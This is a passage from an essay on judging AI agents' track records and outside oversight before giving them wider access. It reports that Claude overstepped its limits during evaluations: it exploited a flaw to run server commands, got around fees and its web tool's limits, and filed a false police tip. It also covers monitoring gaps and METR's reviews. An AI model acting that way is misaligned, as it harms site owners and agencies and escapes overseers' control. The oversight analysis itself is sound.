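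The asymmetry makes sense because a missed failure usually does more harm than some unnecessary supervision. But Zagarella lets each owner set the minimum sample size, and without that number nobody can tell how reliable a good pass rate is.

By the rule of three, a company relying only on an agent's operating record needs a failure-free record three times as long as a given period to show that the agent fails at most once in that period. A moderate rating on the working scale calls for at most one failure in two years, which would take six years without a failure to show. A serious rating would take 120 years. A track record alone can therefore justify wider access only where the company could tolerate several failures a year.

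Raising a payment limit can be such a case. Suppose the payments agent sends payments of up to $5,000 on its own, and a clerk approves anything larger. The company accepts an expected loss of $50,000 a year and assumes it never recovers a wrong payment.

| New limit | Payments a year the clerk would stop checking | Tolerable wrong payments a year | Clean payments needed | Time at the normal rate |
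|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1,500 | 5 | 900 | 7 months |
| $20,000 | 1,800 | 2.5 | 2,160 | 14 months |
| $50,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 6,000 | 3 years |

Only payments between the old limit and the new one count as evidence for raising the limit. The agent may have made 180,000 small payments without an error, but larger invoices are more likely to involve staged contracts, unusual suppliers and fraud. The owner should judge each payment as the agent first proposed it, because the clerk's corrections can hide the agent's errors. Testing the agent on old invoices between the two limits can replace much of the wait for new ones.

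A good overall record can be weak evidence about rare actions. After a year of 7,300 changes without a failure, the infrastructure agent's owner can rule out a failure rate above about one in 2,400. But if only 50 of those changes deleted a server, the owner can only rule out a wrongful deletion rate above about 6%, or three a year. Showing that the agent wrongly deletes a server at most once in two years would require 300 correct deletions, which would take six years of ordinary work or a few days on a copy of the system.

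An owner also must not restart the count after each failure and wait for a lucky streak. Even if nothing changes, an agent that fails once in 100 tasks will eventually complete 300 in a row, after about 1,900 tasks on average. Earlier failures still count unless someone has fixed the cause and retested the agent.

### Anthropic's October disclosure

A track record includes only the failures that somebody noticed. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around token or fee requirements for data, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

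On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic did not detect the submission for about two months. It told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the submission, according to CBS News's *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

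Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, although it considered the real-world impact minimal. It also began changing the model's training, but the suspension did not depend on showing that the new training worked. Cutting access was reasonable even if the model was no more dangerous than before, because the company had learned that it could not rely on noticing such actions promptly. Anthropic reports that the UK AI Security Institute has also stopped providing internet access by default in its hacking tests.

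If failures can take two months to surface, the last two months of a clean record should not count toward wider access. Older clean periods are also weak evidence if the search for failures was not thorough. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found the three break-ins that a configuration error had made possible. The scan had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff noticed this in August while collecting material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and then found a fourth incident from January.

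Anthropic next searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This wider search is much better evidence than the earlier one, though it relied on a Claude model to recognise misconduct by other Claude models.

### METR's review of the risk report

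Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks from its models. In the August 2026 edition, it argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developers did not intend, was low as of July. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment in October. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or the training meant to align the models.

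METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. The conclusion stood, but METR had much less confidence in most of the reasons for it.

The reason an agent was judged safe determines how long that conclusion lasts. A safeguard shown to work may still work with next year's model, but a finding that a model is too weak to do serious harm does not carry over to a stronger one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

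In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk from AI that automates research and development. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

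By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had concluded that the models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Who should judge the evidence

Once an agent is useful, its owner has a reason to interpret new evidence in its favor. Later reviews should therefore be as independent as those required before launch, especially when someone proposes to give the agent more access. But an outside assessor adds little if the owner decides what the assessor sees.

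For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, though it removed nothing. The reviewers came to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They based this view on examples withheld from the public version, so a reader with only the published report could not have reached it.

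On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get more access, similar to an employee's. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the team's six members can use nearly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company cannot veto their risk analysis. For the November review, Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could disclose whether its findings depended significantly on what was removed.

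*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, which can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges says an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

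The objection about authority is the strongest, since METR can criticise a deployment but cannot stop one. Its reviews are still useful, as its published disagreements with Anthropic show, but somebody else, such as a regulator or a large customer, has to be able to act on them. Inside an ordinary company, the assessor of a severe-rated agent should report to someone who can switch the agent off and who does not answer to its owner.

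OpenAI has moved more slowly. It signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the assessors credible but writes that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model is also too narrow, because many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself, such as whether monitoring covers every deployment. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is trying to become an embedded evaluator, but the PocketOS case supports the conclusion, since the danger there came from the token as much as from the model.

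Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that assessors should publish their evidence and methods as well as their verdicts. Otherwise, outsiders cannot tell a rigorous assessor from one the company chose for being friendly. Cotra, who works at METR, accepts that full openness is impossible. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in explained its methods but did not include its prompts or code. A company can't publish its network rules either, but it can publish how many attacks the testers tried, how they chose them and how many succeeded.

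For the infrastructure agent, an outside assessor should be able to see:

- the model version, prompt, tools and credentials now in use, next to the ones the company tested
- complete logs of tool calls, from periods the assessor chooses
- every failed test and incident, with the time it took to notice each one
- the results of planted requests, and the approval records from the same months
- a copy of the system on which the assessor can repeat any test of a limit

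The assessor should also be free to question the engineers without a manager present, because undocumented credentials and workarounds rarely appear in a report. For this agent, a review every six months and after any change that affects a severe result seems reasonable. The documents assistant doesn't need an outside assessor, because its builder can repeat the permission check in an afternoon whenever the search service changes.
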